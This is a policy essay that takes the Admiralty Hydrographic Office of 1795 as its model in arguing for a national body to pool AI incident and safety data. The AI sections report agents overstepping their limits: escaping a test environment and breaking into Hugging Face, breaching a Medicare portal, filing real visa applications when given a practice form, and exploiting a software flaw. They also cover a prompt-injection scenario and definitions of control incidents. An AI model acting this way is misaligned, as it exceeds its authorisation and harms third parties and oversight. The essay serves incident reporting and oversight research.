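# Pooling AI incident and safety data in a national body: the Admiralty Hydrographic Office as a model

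## The Hydrographic Office and the argument for an AI counterpart

On 12 August 1795 King George III signed an order creating a Hydrographic Office inside the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. Hydrography is the measuring and describing of seas and coasts, mainly for safe navigation. The new office had to sort and compare the charts and surveys that the navy had accumulated and turn them into printed charts for the fleet. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now describe a similar problem in their own field, where many different people hold records of how AI systems fail and nobody has the job of putting those records together. One possible response is a national organisation that would compile and publish records of AI failures, roughly as the Hydrographic Office did for rocks and shoals.

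### Sea charts before 1795

A sea chart is a map for navigation. Most charts give high and low water marks and the depth of the water, and many mark reefs, wrecks, lights, buoys and beacons, according to The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Sea charts*. Somebody had to measure each depth shown. A captain who has never visited a coast can avoid a rock that another crew found, provided the rock was added to the chart and the captain has a copy.

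In the eighteenth century both of those steps often failed. Navigation on a British warship was the job of the master, a specialist warrant officer, and the navy expected him to buy his own charts from commercial publishers in London, according to Hydro International's *Past Practitioners*. *Charting the Oceans* (Batchelor, 2025) adds that he also had to keep the charts up to date and do any surveying. Private firms were the only distributors of charts to the navy and to merchant ships, and they engraved a chart only if they expected enough buyers to cover the cost. *The Evolution of the English Nautical Chart* (Robinson, 1952) reports that surveys of less frequented waters therefore lay untouched in the Admiralty's archives, next to others that security rules kept from the publishers altogether. In 1698, for example, the Admiralty had the main ports of the south coast resurveyed, but secrecy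 kept the results out of later editions of the atlases that sailors used. Even so, the Admiralty usually let officers publish their surveys for their own profit, and James Cook's survey of Newfoundland reached the public in 1775 through a commercial atlas.

The charts on sale could also contradict one another. People said of the charts available at the battle of Quiberon Bay, off Brittany, in 1759 that no two looked alike and none looked much like the bay. Morris (1995), in *The Royal Naval Hydrographic Service 1795-1995*, writes that throughout the century's wars the navy lost more ships to wreck or stranding than to enemy action, while its officers' manuscript charts sat unused in the Admiralty's attics. These losses alone don't show how many ships better charts would have saved.

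Even printed charts that the Admiralty had paid for sat unused. After 1795 the first Hydrographer, Alexander Dalrymple, found hundreds of duplicates dating from 1748 to 1793. Webb (2010), in *The Expansion of British Naval Hydrographic Administration, 1808-1829*, calculates that they would have given only six ships a full set of the 28 charts, which did not completely cover any one region.

The Admiralty's governing Board said it needed the new office because it had "a mass of information requiring digest" and no staff to digest it, so naval officers went without that information. It wanted a Hydrographer to look after the charts it already held or later received, and to collect and compile whatever would improve navigation. He was to supply the navy either by buying charts from publishers or by constructing them from surveys already in the building, according to an archival note, SNAC's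 *Great Britain Admiralty Hydrographic Department*. The order did not tell him to send out survey ships. *Foundations for International Cooperation in the Field of Hydrography* (Webb, 2010) notes that France had founded such an office in 1720 and Denmark in 1785, and that the East India Company employed its own hydrographer. That hydrographer was Dalrymple, whom the Admiralty also hired.

At first, the office existed to compare records from many sources, resolve conflicts between them and combine them into one usable set. It did not issue its first chart until 1800.

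### Who knows how AI systems fail

In this report, a developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains advanced AI models. A customer is an organisation, such as a bank or hospital, that only uses a model. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.

Suppose that a developer, Firm A, is testing an agent. Engineers ask it to free some disk space, and it proposes to delete the backup copies of a database because nobody has opened them for a year. Every step needs a person's approval, and an engineer refuses. This is a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Firm A then repeats the task a few hundred times. A written instruction to spare the backups often fails, whereas locking the files works every time. Both results are safety findings, meaning research or test results about how models fail or which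 safeguards work, disappointing results included. Firm A locks its files and tells nobody. The following spring a clinic starts using an agent from Firm B, whose engineers have relied on a written instruction. The agent deletes the clinic's backups the day before its main database breaks down, and the patient records are gone. That is an AI incident: an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside the limits set for it. (Laws and databases draw the line in different places.)

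Several parties hold real knowledge of this kind, and developers hold the most. They keep detailed logs of their own systems' failures, but each developer sees only its own, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, calls depth without breadth. What a developer discloses, and when, depends a good deal on the developer. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been told to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form and, when the copy failed to load, had found the real form online. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Other disclosures came late or under pressure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer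 and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

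Customers see a different set of failures, which appear when an agent is used in an actual business. The spectacular ones make the news, as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that nobody collects the subtler failures, which organisations regularly discover internally and outsiders never hear about.

Outside researchers find flaws too, but often cannot tell where to report them. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts. A single flaw can affect many developers' models, but those who receive a report do not pass it on by default, so a researcher must report the flaw to each developer separately, on forms that ask for different things. Eight of the 12 systems had some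 arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found the largest gap in sharing between developers.

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from journalists, and the best-known public databases, including the AI Incident Database, rely largely on press reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many cases from large, English-speaking companies. They also cover near-misses poorly, because journalists seldom report events in which nothing went visibly wrong.

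Regulators also receive some reports, under laws that are mostly new. The largest test of these laws so far came in summer 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but California officials said the event fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that even the European rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry.

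So Firm B can remain unaware of a flaw that Firm A knows about without anyone breaking a rule. Firm A has no general duty to disclose it, and may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits or of helping a competitor. A researcher who finds the same flaw may tell only Firm A, and newspapers report it only after the clinic has lost its records. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes such lessons as "currently learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all".

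Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after news of the Hugging Face break-in spread, other developers quickly identified similar incidents at their own firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The firms may have learned where to look from the news, or they may have already known about the incidents and not disclosed them. In either case, publicity brought the incidents to light without any central office.

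### The argument in six premises

The argument from analogy goes like this. Knowledge of hazards at sea lay scattered and partly unused, a national office collected it and issued it in usable form, and ships could then steer by it. Knowledge of hazards in AI is scattered in the same way, so a country should set up a central body, meaning a national organisation that would receive, check, combine and distribute incident data and safety findings. An analogy can suggest what such an argument needs, but it cannot prove any of it. Charts could have worked perfectly and the AI version still fail, if AI differs from the sea at a point that matters. Written out, the argument needs six premises:

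1. Developers hold knowledge of hazards that others lack.
2. That knowledge is useful beyond the system it came from.
3. A central body could obtain it.
4. The body could check it and combine it with what others report.
5. Those who received the result would act on it.
6. The gains would exceed the costs, including misuse of the information and a loss of candour among those who report.

Premise 1 seems the most likely to be true. The late disclosures by OpenAI and Google show that developers knew things for weeks that governments or the public did not. How much developers never disclose is harder to judge, because nobody outside the companies can measure it.

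Premise 2 was easy to support at sea, because a rock that sinks one ship can sink the next, and it stays where it is. AI models, however, differ from one another, and developers replace them within months. Still, flaws that run across many models, and the matching incidents found after the Hugging Face break-in, suggest that some lessons from one model apply to others. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, believes that lessons carry over and that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they lack a shared record. Yet McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, also stresses how little some failures have in common, comparing a camera that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate with faked faces that got past a bank's identity checks. Premise 2 may well be true of some kinds of failure and false of others.

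The analogy with 1795 is weakest at premise 3. The Admiralty already owned the papers it needed and only had to have someone go through them. AI logs belong to private companies, and McGregor points out that a company that records harm done by its product may be creating evidence for the people suing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful and treats removing names from incident data as a solvable engineering problem. That may be right, but companies would still have to agree to hand the data over. The same paper proposes that insurers lead the pooling, and *AI Security Priorities* lists industry consortia and public-private hybrids among the options. A government that accepted all six premises would therefore still have to show why it should run the body itself.

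Hydrography and AI differ on premise 4. A surveyor who doubted a depth could sail back and measure it again, but checking a report about an AI model requires the same version of the model, accessed in the same way. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms collect little beyond the model's name.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but the history of charts gives some reason to take it seriously. Robinson recounts that for much of the eighteenth century publishers kept reissuing old charts with few corrections, because the average seaman did not see how a more accurate one would help him. Demand changed once sextants and chronometers let navigators see for themselves that the charts were wrong. GovAI wants developers to be required to draw up plans for fixing failures, with somebody following up afterwards. This would hardly be necessary if a good report were enough to change practice.

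Premise 6 is about whether the case for pooling outweighs the harm it might do. An account of how an agent escaped from its test environment could help someone make another agent do the same. Engineers who expect a regulator or a court to read their notes may write fewer of them, and the pool would then contain less than developers used to know. Secrecy also does harm, as it had at the Admiralty for a century before 1795. Security rules kept new surveys from the commercial publishers that the navy bought its charts from, so its own captains sailed without the new surveys.

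## What the Admiralty's office did, and whether it reduced shipwrecks

For about twenty years after it printed its first chart, the Hydrographic Office supplied only the navy. Many of the Admiralty's surveys lay unused in its own attics, and anyone could buy the commercial charts. It would therefore be mostly wrong to say that rival owners hid their charts until the state collected them and gave every ship the same trusted set. Whether the office's work reduced shipwrecks is harder to establish, because ships, lighthouses and private charts all improved in the same years.

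### How much of the problem was secrecy

The Admiralty kept some charts secret, including the surveys of south-coast ports that it ordered in 1698. So did the East India Company. Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar (2021) report in *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution* that the large-scale charts Dalrymple made for the Company were for its use only. But the Company had a monopoly of British trade with India until 1814, so before then few other British merchants could have sailed in the waters those charts covered.

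Inside the Admiralty, neglect seems to have been a bigger problem than secrecy. Officers could usually publish their surveys if they found a publisher, and the Board's complaint in 1795 was that it lacked staff. Robinson gives an earlier example from Scotland, where the mapmaker John Adair received £600 in 1698 to survey the west coast and never published the result. The Admiralty discussed setting up a hydrographic office in 1770, but operations in North America took priority and the idea lapsed for 25 years. Neither Robinson nor Morris counts how many surveys were secret and how many were merely forgotten, so the comparison is a matter of judgement. Still, the order of 1795 was a remedy for neglect, since it provided for someone to be paid to sort the papers for the navy's benefit and included no commitment to the public.

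The problem with many commercial charts was their age. John Seller launched his sea atlas, the *English Pilot*, in 1670. He printed it largely from second-hand Dutch copper plates, many of them out of date and bound for scrap, and replaced the Dutch titles with his own. Captain Greenvile Collins based a later atlas on a survey of the British coast finished in 1688, but publishers were still reissuing it in 1792. By then better private charts were on sale, and the Admiralty's office did not yet exist. John Hamilton Moore, a retired sailor who taught navigation, published a large chart of the English Channel in 1786. According to Kelly and colleagues, Moore estimated he had sold more than 5,000 copies by 1792.

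France and Denmark had national chart offices before Britain did. The French office, founded in 1720, took 17 years to produce its first charts and was selling charts to the public before the century ended. Poul Löwenörn, a Danish officer who had served in the French navy, set up the Copenhagen office in 1784 according to Webb's thesis, or 1785 according to Webb's article.

### Dalrymple and the Chart Committee

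Dalrymple began by searching the Admiralty's cupboards to find out which original surveys it owned. He then had to turn them into charts. Since the 1770s surveyors had been able to fix a ship's position precisely while measuring depths, so a survey could contain far more depths than would fit on a printed sheet, and someone had to choose the ones that mattered to a navigator. Dalrymple was meticulous about this and had little help. As late as 1808, according to Webb, the office consisted of the Hydrographer, an assistant, an engraver and two draughtsmen.

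The first chart appeared in November 1800, more than five years after the King signed the order. It showed an anchorage at the island of Houat in Quiberon Bay, for which the navy had carried contradictory charts in 1759. Output rose after that, but Morris calls it "more of a trickle than a stream".

By 1807 the Board had lost patience. It told Dalrymple to buy every chart published in England and select the best for the fleet. He bought more than a thousand, then said he was not qualified to choose between them and suggested that a committee of experienced officers do it. The Board appointed Captain Columbine, Captain Thomas Hurd and Sir Home Popham. Dalrymple soon regretted the idea and complained that the Chart Committee was exceeding its instructions. According to Robinson, Dalrymple also refused to let Hurd and Columbine see relevant documents, against the Board's orders.

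In March 1808 the committee reported, naming the charts that ships should carry and proposing a complete system for keeping them supplied. In May the Board dismissed Dalrymple, who died three weeks later. Historians disagree about why the Board dismissed him. Morris and Robinson stress his slowness and obstruction, whereas Webb thinks the crisis came when Dalrymple put his belief in international cooperation above the Admiralty's wishes.

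Whatever the reason for Dalrymple's dismissal, the episode exposed a weakness in how he worked. He would not issue a chart until it met his standard, and in the meantime captains sailed with whatever their masters had bought. The committee instead asked which existing charts were good enough to use now. Three naval officers answered that in months, mostly from material that had been on sale in London all along.

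### Hurd's boxes and the captains' pay

The Board gave Dalrymple's job to Hurd, who had surveyed Bermuda and the approaches to Brest. Hurd put together a boxed set of charts for each station, meaning each region where the navy kept ships. A ship received a box when it joined the station and returned it for inspection when it left, and the staff replaced any missing or outdated charts. The main dockyards held spares. For the first time, the navy had a routine way to get the same information to every ship in an area.

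Hurd also began commissioning surveys to fill gaps in the charts. Naval captains would have resented instructions from a civilian like Dalrymple, but Hurd was a serving officer. In June 1809 he asked for a vessel to determine the true position of the dangers off England's east coast, and the Admiralty lent him a gun-brig that summer. After 1815, peace freed ships and men for the work, and from 1817 surveying officers received extra pay. When Hurd died in 1823, nine naval ships and two hired vessels were surveying, from home waters to Canada and Australia.

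Ordinary warships also had to supply information. Webb describes a rule that commanding officers had to send in their remarks on navigation before they could collect their pay. The rule brought in much material from the places where the navy was busiest. It also recreated the problem of 1795 on a smaller scale, because many remarks repeated one another and the office made little use of them for years.

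The office solved this problem under Hurd's successor, the Arctic explorer William Edward Parry, who ran it from 1823 to 1829, though he was away for more than two of those years. The office catalogued the remarks, worked through them and printed the results as sailing directions, books that describe a coast and explain how to approach its harbours. A captain who had the book could see what the office already knew and report only what was new. Morris credits Parry with the first bound volumes, although Webb points out that the office had occasionally issued sailing directions since Dalrymple's time. Parry also set standard scales for surveys and required each surveyor to submit a written report with the finished chart.

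Foreign charts were harder to get. Hurd sent 42 charts to the Spanish hydrographic office in 1817, hoping for a regular exchange, and agreed to one with Denmark two years later. In 1828 Parry proposed exchanging charts every six months with six other countries. He was embarrassed that London's chart sellers obtained foreign charts more easily than the Admiralty did. But officials objected on grounds of cost and protocol, so British diplomats bought the charts he wanted instead, as Webb recounts.

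### Selling charts to the public

Before 1795 a naval officer's survey might reach merchant captains through a commercial atlas. Once the Admiralty could print its own charts, it had less reason to let officers take their surveys to private publishers, and it did not sell the charts it printed. So for a while the new office may have made some naval surveys harder for merchants to get.

Sources disagree about when that changed. Morris says that the first sales reached the accounts only after Hurd's death and that the first catalogues date from Parry's time. Webb, who worked from the Board's minutes and Hurd's letters, dates both earlier. In Webb's account, Hurd asked for permission to sell charts in October 1816, and the Board refused. It agreed in November 1819, after the London chart sellers Laurie and Whittle petitioned. Hurd presented a printed catalogue of 575 charts on 28 June 1821,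 and the Admiralty announced the sale two days later. The National Library of Scotland's *Admiralty Charts of Scottish coasts, 1795-1963* also gives 1821 for the first sales, which is the better-supported date. Parry may have received the credit because nobody has found a complete copy of the 1821 catalogue, and the oldest that survives, from 1825, belongs to his time.

The charts sold badly. The five agents' sales for the first half of 1828 came to about £250. Hurd had set low prices so that nobody would profit from copying the charts, but the agents worked on commission and earned more from private charts, which were more expensive. Several agents also published their own charts. In 1829 Parry and his successor, Francis Beaufort, told the Board that these firms seemed to want the agency mainly to get new information early and put it into their own products. In September 1829 a maker of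 scientific instruments who published no charts became the sole agent.

Many merchant captains had sensible reasons to stay with private charts. Kelly and colleagues explain that these "bluebacks", named after the colour of their backing paper, came with detailed manuals on entering ports and showed hazards clearly enough to read by candlelight. Admiralty charts were cheaper, yet most masters preferred bluebacks until well into the nineteenth century. By 1882, Admiralty charts and sailing directions had been on public sale for decades. Yet Webb cites an official memorandum from that year according to which merchant ships had been lost or damaged in almost every year since 1857 because they did not carry the latest versions.

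### Corrections, and Beaufort's backlog

A printed chart goes out of date when somebody moves a buoy or finds a new rock. The office therefore issued Notices to Mariners, regular bulletins that sailors use to correct their charts. Morris credits them to Beaufort, who published them in the *Nautical Magazine* from 1832 and later as a separate series.

Such notices existed before Beaufort made them regular. Webb found earlier ones in naval circulars and newspapers, along with small printed patches for sailors to paste over the faulty part of a chart. When a floating light appeared on the Kish Bank, near Dublin, the Admiralty printed at least 210 copies of a notice and sent them to twelve places, sending the most to the busiest. A newspaper notice reached more people, but the Admiralty could not know whether a given ship's crew had seen it. In 1830 a writer in a service journal was still complaining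 that information about dangers was "closeted up at the Hydrographic Office".

Sometimes the office itself made the error. In 1828 Parry discovered that a chart based on a French original gave depths in feet instead of fathoms. A fathom is six feet, so a navigator who read the figures as fathoms would have thought the water six times deeper than it was. Parry sent 16 corrected copies to the South American station, asked for the old ones to be destroyed and wanted a receipt for every replacement. He could do this because the navy had the faulty copies and he knew where they had gone.

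Beaufort, who ran the office for 25 years from 1829, tried to prevent such mistakes by examining everything himself before it was released, and he often sent work back for correction. Output still grew. The National Library of Scotland counts 44 Admiralty charts of home waters in 1829 and 255 in 1855, when he retired. But he left behind many finished surveys awaiting his approval. Morris thinks this attention to detail took no account of how urgently sailors needed the results, and that the notices only partly made up for it.

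Charts and warnings together worked better than either alone. Engraving a chart took a long time and an error could sink a ship, so careful checking made sense. A warning about a newly discovered rock could be short and go out at once, and the office could add the rock to the printed chart later.

### Did fewer ships sink?

Morris gives no numbers for his claim that the navy lost more ships to wreck than to the enemy. Even if the claim is right, it describes only the years before the office had done anything. Simple counts from later years would not show whether the office reduced shipwrecks either. After 1815 the navy was much smaller and did little fighting, so losses of every kind would have fallen even without the office's charts.

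A proper test would compare wrecks per ship per year at sea before and after 1795. Each of Hurd's boxes covered a particular station, so a historian could run a sharper test by checking whether wrecks fell sooner on well-charted stations than on those for which the office had little to include. Neither Morris nor Webb reports figures of this kind.

The records of merchant ships are better evidence. For each route, Kelly and colleagues divided the number of ships reported lost in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, by the number of voyages. They compared two peacetime periods, one before the office existed and one shortly after it began selling charts. The table gives the percentage of one-way voyages in the foreign trade of Britain and Ireland on which the ship was lost.

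| Route | 1784–1786 | 1824–1826 |
|---|---|---|
| West Indies and Africa | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| United States | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Mediterranean | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Spain, Portugal and France | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Canada | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Baltic | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| North Sea | 0.2 | 0.4 |

On the first four routes the risk fell by roughly half. Insurance prices support this. The premium for a summer voyage from London to New York dropped from 2.1% of the insured value in the 1780s to 1.2% in the 1820s. But some of the change reflects different kinds of voyage. The early West Indies figure includes ships that called in Africa to collect slaves, which was much more dangerous than sailing direct. Britain banned that trade in 1807. Changes in trade also explain some of the increases. More ships were sailing the Baltic in winter, and the Canadian route had filled with old vessels carrying timber, some of it stacked on deck.

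The records are also patchy. Kelly and colleagues compared the losses listed for 1834 in *Lloyd's List*, the official ship registers and a modern compilation on Wikipedia. Each source listed between 495 and 567 losses, but only 164 of the 1,006 different losses appeared in all three. Most of the gaps were for small coastal vessels, which the table leaves out. *Lloyd's List* received reports from about twice as many ports in 1825 as in 1785, so it probably missed fewer losses in the later period. If so, the real improvement was larger than the measured one.

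People at the time did not notice the improvement, and by the 1830s many believed shipwreck was becoming more likely. Britain's merchant fleet had grown from about one million tons in the 1780s to 2.5 million in 1831, so there were more ships to lose. The *Nautical Magazine* was also printing detailed accounts of individual wrecks alongside Beaufort's notices.

### What else could explain the fall

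The office could have contributed little directly to the improvement on merchant routes, because it sold no charts to merchants until the middle of 1821 and few for years afterwards, and losses had already fallen by 1824–1826. Kelly and colleagues think better charts were probably a primary cause of the improvement, since most ships were lost near the coast, but they mean mainly private charts like Moore's. Some of the Admiralty's information may have reached merchant captains through private publishers who copied it, a practice Parry and Beaufort complained about.

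Both periods were peaceful, so peace does not explain the pattern, at least not directly. Chronometers, the clocks that let navigators work out longitude, explain little of it, despite the credit they popularly get. They were expensive and unreliable, only 7% of British warships had one in 1802, and few merchant ships carried one before the middle of the century. Steam also came too late to matter much. By the mid-1820s small steamers were pulling stranded ships off the shore, which would have kept some of them out of the loss figures, but sailing ships still dominated the ocean routes.

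Lighthouses are a more serious rival explanation. The United Kingdom had about 15 in the middle of the eighteenth century, 57 by 1800 and 118 by 1830. Lighthouses prevent the same accidents as charts, so a fall in coastal wrecks alone cannot show which was responsible.

Ships were also becoming sturdier. The share of the merchant fleet with copper sheathing, which kept shipworm out of hulls, grew from 3% in 1786 to 36% in 1830–1831. More ships had iron brackets and watertight decks. *Technological Dynamism in a Stagnant Sector*, an earlier paper by Kelly and Ó Gráda, reports that between 1760 and 1825 the risk that an Atlantic ship would be wrecked fell by a third, while the risk that it would founder (fill with water and sink) fell by two thirds. Charts help ships avoid rocks but don't prevent leaks, so they can explain little of the drop in foundering, the larger of the two improvements.

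The East India Company adopted nearly all these improvements early, including its own charts, strong ships, chronometers and officers trained in astronomical navigation. Its losses fell from 1.3% of voyages in 1783–1791 to 0.6% in the 1820s, when the rate for all British ships on Asian routes was about 3%. This is good evidence that the improvements together reduced losses. We can learn almost nothing from it about the effect of the charts alone, because the Company's ships had the other improvements too.

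Individual disasters are also hard to assign to one cause. In 1707 a fleet under Admiral Shovell struck the Isles of Scilly and 2,000 people died. The charts placed the islands nine miles too far north, but the navigators had also failed to allow for a ten-degree difference between magnetic and true north, so a correct chart might not have saved them. A century later the Admiralty pointed out, in a circular that Webb quotes from the archives, that accidents were still happening because of poor navigation rather than poor charts.

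None of these works isolates the effect of charts on shipwrecks, either for charts in general or for the Admiralty's. The office probably prevented some wrecks, since it gave naval captains charts of waters where they had previously had bad charts or none, and the 1882 memorandum describes ships that had accidents because they lacked its charts. But the office's history does not prove that pooling information cut losses by a particular amount. The best-documented fall in losses was among ships that mostly used charts from other sources.

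### What the office depended on

The office succeeded at the narrower job of collecting information about hazards, checking it and getting it to the navy. Its most obvious advantage, which a similar body might lack, was the navy's command over its officers. The navy could withhold an officer's pay until he sent in his remarks, issue him a box of charts and tell him to destroy an old one. Merchant captains were under no such orders, and they were slow to buy the charts even when they were cheap. AI developers are also outside any such chain of command.

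Even within the navy, the Board had more authority than the Hydrographer. Many senior surveyors wrote directly to the Board, where good work was more likely to win them promotion, and Hurd mostly advised. Dalrymple had the same title as Hurd and many of the same papers, but he had no power to order a ship to sea.

It also helped that rocks don't move, so it was worth engraving charts from papers that had been stored in an attic for decades. Lights, buoys and sandbanks did change, but slowly enough for printed notices to report the changes in time.

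The state provided most of the office's money. The National Library of Scotland describes revenue from public sales as growing, but it was small in the 1820s. In 1820 the office spent £773 on instruments for survey and exploration ships, about three times the value of its agents' sales in the first half of 1828. The office could send ships to survey an empty coast because taxpayers bore the expense, while private publishers had to recover their costs from customers and could not. Selling charts to the public was also useful because it let outsiders find fault with them. The press sometimes blamed an Admiralty chart for the loss of a ship.

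Finally, the office had to inform its own side without informing the enemy. It never published everything, and even in peacetime, in the 1820s, it held back some charts, mostly of waters in or near the Americas where the navy might have to fight. Wartime notices needed particular care. In 1814 the Admiralty told sailors that lights were burning again at Kykduin, on the Dutch coast, but warned them not to conclude that the nearby port of Den Helder was in British hands, because the French were still there.

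The two world wars made the problem much larger. Allied warships and merchant ships needed to know about minefields and wrecks, but the same information would have helped German captains. The office issued several series of Notices to Mariners with different levels of secrecy. It also kept the shipping authorities fully informed and let them tell each ship what it needed to know for its voyage. Morris considers that this worked, but gives no count of leaks or of ships saved. Military work also kept other information off the charts, and by the end of the First World War every charting nation had a backlog. Their hydrographers met in London in 1919 to find a way of clearing it together, and in 1921 they set up a permanent international bureau in Monaco.

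## Which AI incidents and safety findings are worth pooling

Hurd's captains needed no definition of a hazard to write their remarks on navigation, but there is no settled idea of what belongs in a report about AI. An agent that files a form on the wrong website may do no damage, yet other developers might learn a good deal from the mistake. When a criminal uses an AI model to commit fraud, people are harmed, but engineers may learn little because the model did what its user asked. A central body would have to decide which of these incidents to collect. It would also have to judge which lessons apply to other companies' models, as premise 2 requires, because there is little point in collecting the rest.

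### Definitions based on harm

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) sorts events by whether they have caused harm. (The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries that agrees common standards.) The paper defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It can also be a violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The paper calls it an AI hazard if the harm has not happened but plausibly could. It adds more serious categories, up to an AI disaster, and labels all its definitions as drafts.

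The AI Incident Database has a shorter test, which McGregor, Paeth and Lam set out in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors can list a case from a press report without first proving it. The definition covers some events that the OECD would call hazards, because it includes near harms. The similarity is partly explained by McGregor and Paeth's work as experts on the OECD's definitions, which is reported by the Digital Safety Research Institute, where both worked.

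Both definitions cover deliberate misuse, because neither depends on whether somebody told the AI system to do what it did. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes customers who used the company's models to build a network of fake dating apps to defraud people, and others who built systems to monitor dissidents. If the apps defrauded anyone, the OECD would call that an incident. Police and fraud investigators need such cases. An engineer studying why agents exceed their instructions would mostly have to filter them out, but might still ask why the model complied.

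### A definition based on control

In October 2026 three United States agencies published a definition that leaves harm out. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their guidance is for organisations that train or test "super intelligence" agents, the current US government term for the most advanced AI agents. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a control incident has three elements:

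- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator (whoever runs the agent) nor an attacker instructed them.
- The actions compromise the rules or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps people in charge of it. These rules can be explicit or implicit.

It doesn't matter whether the actions affected anyone outside the organisation. A control near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

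The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or writes to strangers may cause a control incident without hacking anything.

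A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program, and it exists whether or not anybody has exploited it. In one group of cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), its Claude model exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server. The people who maintain the software need to hear about the flaw, preferably before anyone else does, while other AI developers need to hear that Claude exploited it without being asked. A central body should therefore split such an episode into two records and send one to each group.

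Even NIST uses the word "incident" in more than one sense. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "incidents" for cyberattacks on AI systems as well as for harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Two companies could each follow a NIST document faithfully and submit quite different sets of cases.

### The visa applications

The 20 visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 are a good test of these definitions, because the facts are fairly simple and the harm was slight. A model under test submitted the real form when its practice copy failed to load. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that the model filed one application in May and 19 in August, through a form open to the public. Anthropic found out in late September and told the department on 8 October.

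Anthropic describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and considers them much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. The White House task force on advanced AI called the same events "unauthorized and fraudulent". A definition should let people who disagree that strongly about how serious an event was still agree on what kind of event it was.

Under the OECD's definitions, this was probably a hazard. The department processed none of the applications and found no damage to its systems. Somebody may have wasted time on them, but that is hard to fit into the OECD's list of harms. Calling it a hazard requires describing a plausible route to harm. For instance, if the model had completed an application in a real person's name, that person might have had trouble with a later one. A sceptic could reply that incomplete forms would never have got that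 far, and the word "plausibly" does not settle the disagreement. Applying the AI Incident Database's term "near harm" requires much the same judgement.

The control definition fits better. The task was limited to a practice copy, and the model went beyond that copy without being told to. Hoefer also thinks the case looks like a control incident. The only real doubt is about the word "significant", since the agencies list severity scores as future work.

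The case was not misuse, and it involved no software vulnerability, because the website accepted a form as it would have from anybody. It is less clear whether it was a cybersecurity incident. The federal definition that the agencies quote covers threats to information and computer systems, which this was not, but it also covers violations of law and of acceptable-use policies. If the applications were rightly called "fraudulent", they may qualify on that ground alone.

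None of the definitions makes it clear whether the twenty applications were one incident, two (May and August) or twenty. A body that counted applications would report a spike in incidents at the State Department in August, while one that counted causes would add a single case. Keeping one record for each cause, with the number of acts noted in it, would avoid this discrepancy.

### The same case with different facts

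Small changes to the facts move the case in and out of the definitions.

Suppose a stranger had planted text on a web page telling any AI model that read it to file the real form. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agencies treat the resulting act as instructed, so they would not count it as a control incident if the injection was the primary cause. The OECD and the AI Incident Database would classify the event the same way with or without the injection. The agencies' exclusion makes sense in theory, because a model that obeys the wrong person has a different fault from one that acts on its own. But a developer who finds 20 stray applications in its logs does not yet know whether anybody planted an instruction. If a central body accepted only control incidents, the developer would have to finish its investigation before knowing whether to report. Other developers would also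 want to know about the injection, since their agents read the same web.

If something had blocked the form, the classification would depend on what blocked it. If the developer's filter stopped the model from reaching the live site, the limit held, and the agencies would call it a near-miss. If the model reached the site and the State Department rejected the form, this was probably still a control incident, because the model had already left the task it was given. The AI Incident Database would be unlikely to include either case, because it relies on press reports and there would be none.

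Finally, suppose researchers built a sealed copy of the situation, with a broken practice form and an imitation of the real website. They ran it 200 times, and the model filed the "real" form in 30 of them. Nobody outside the laboratory received anything. The control definition covers testing and needs no outside victim, so read literally it might include all 30. But the researchers put the imitation site there to see whether the model would use it, so it would be odd to say that using it compromised their controls. The result is a safety finding, and in one respect it is more useful than the incident because it gives a rate of 30 in 200. The 20 actual applications do not show how often the model met a broken form and stopped.

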